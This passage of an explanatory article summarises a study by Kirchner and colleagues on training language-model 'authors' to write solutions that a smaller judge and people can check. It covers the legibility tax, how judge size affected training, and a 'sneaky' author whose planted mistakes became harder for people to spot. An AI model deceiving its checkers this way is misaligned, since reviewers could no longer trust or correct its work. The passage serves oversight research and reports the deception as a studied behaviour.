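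Over several rounds, the judge became harder to fool, and people checked the helpful author's solutions faster and more accurately. At the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that a second model could avoid the loss by rewriting an accurate solution in a form that people can check.

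The sneaky author's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have had design flaws. They suggest training critics on the sneaky author's solutions, much as CriticGPT learned from bugs that people had planted.

Training worked with judges that had used about 1/1,000 to 1/60 as much computing power as the author, but was unstable with one that had used 1/10,000. A judge the same size as the author also did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a sneaky author can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

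Unlike debate, this method needs correct answers throughout training, and the judge sees each solution without an opponent's objections. Kirchner and colleagues hope to extend it to code, where test suites could supply some of the answers. An author trained this way might learn to write a 4,000-line change that a reviewer can follow, but training would not penalize a flaw that the tests and the judge both miss.
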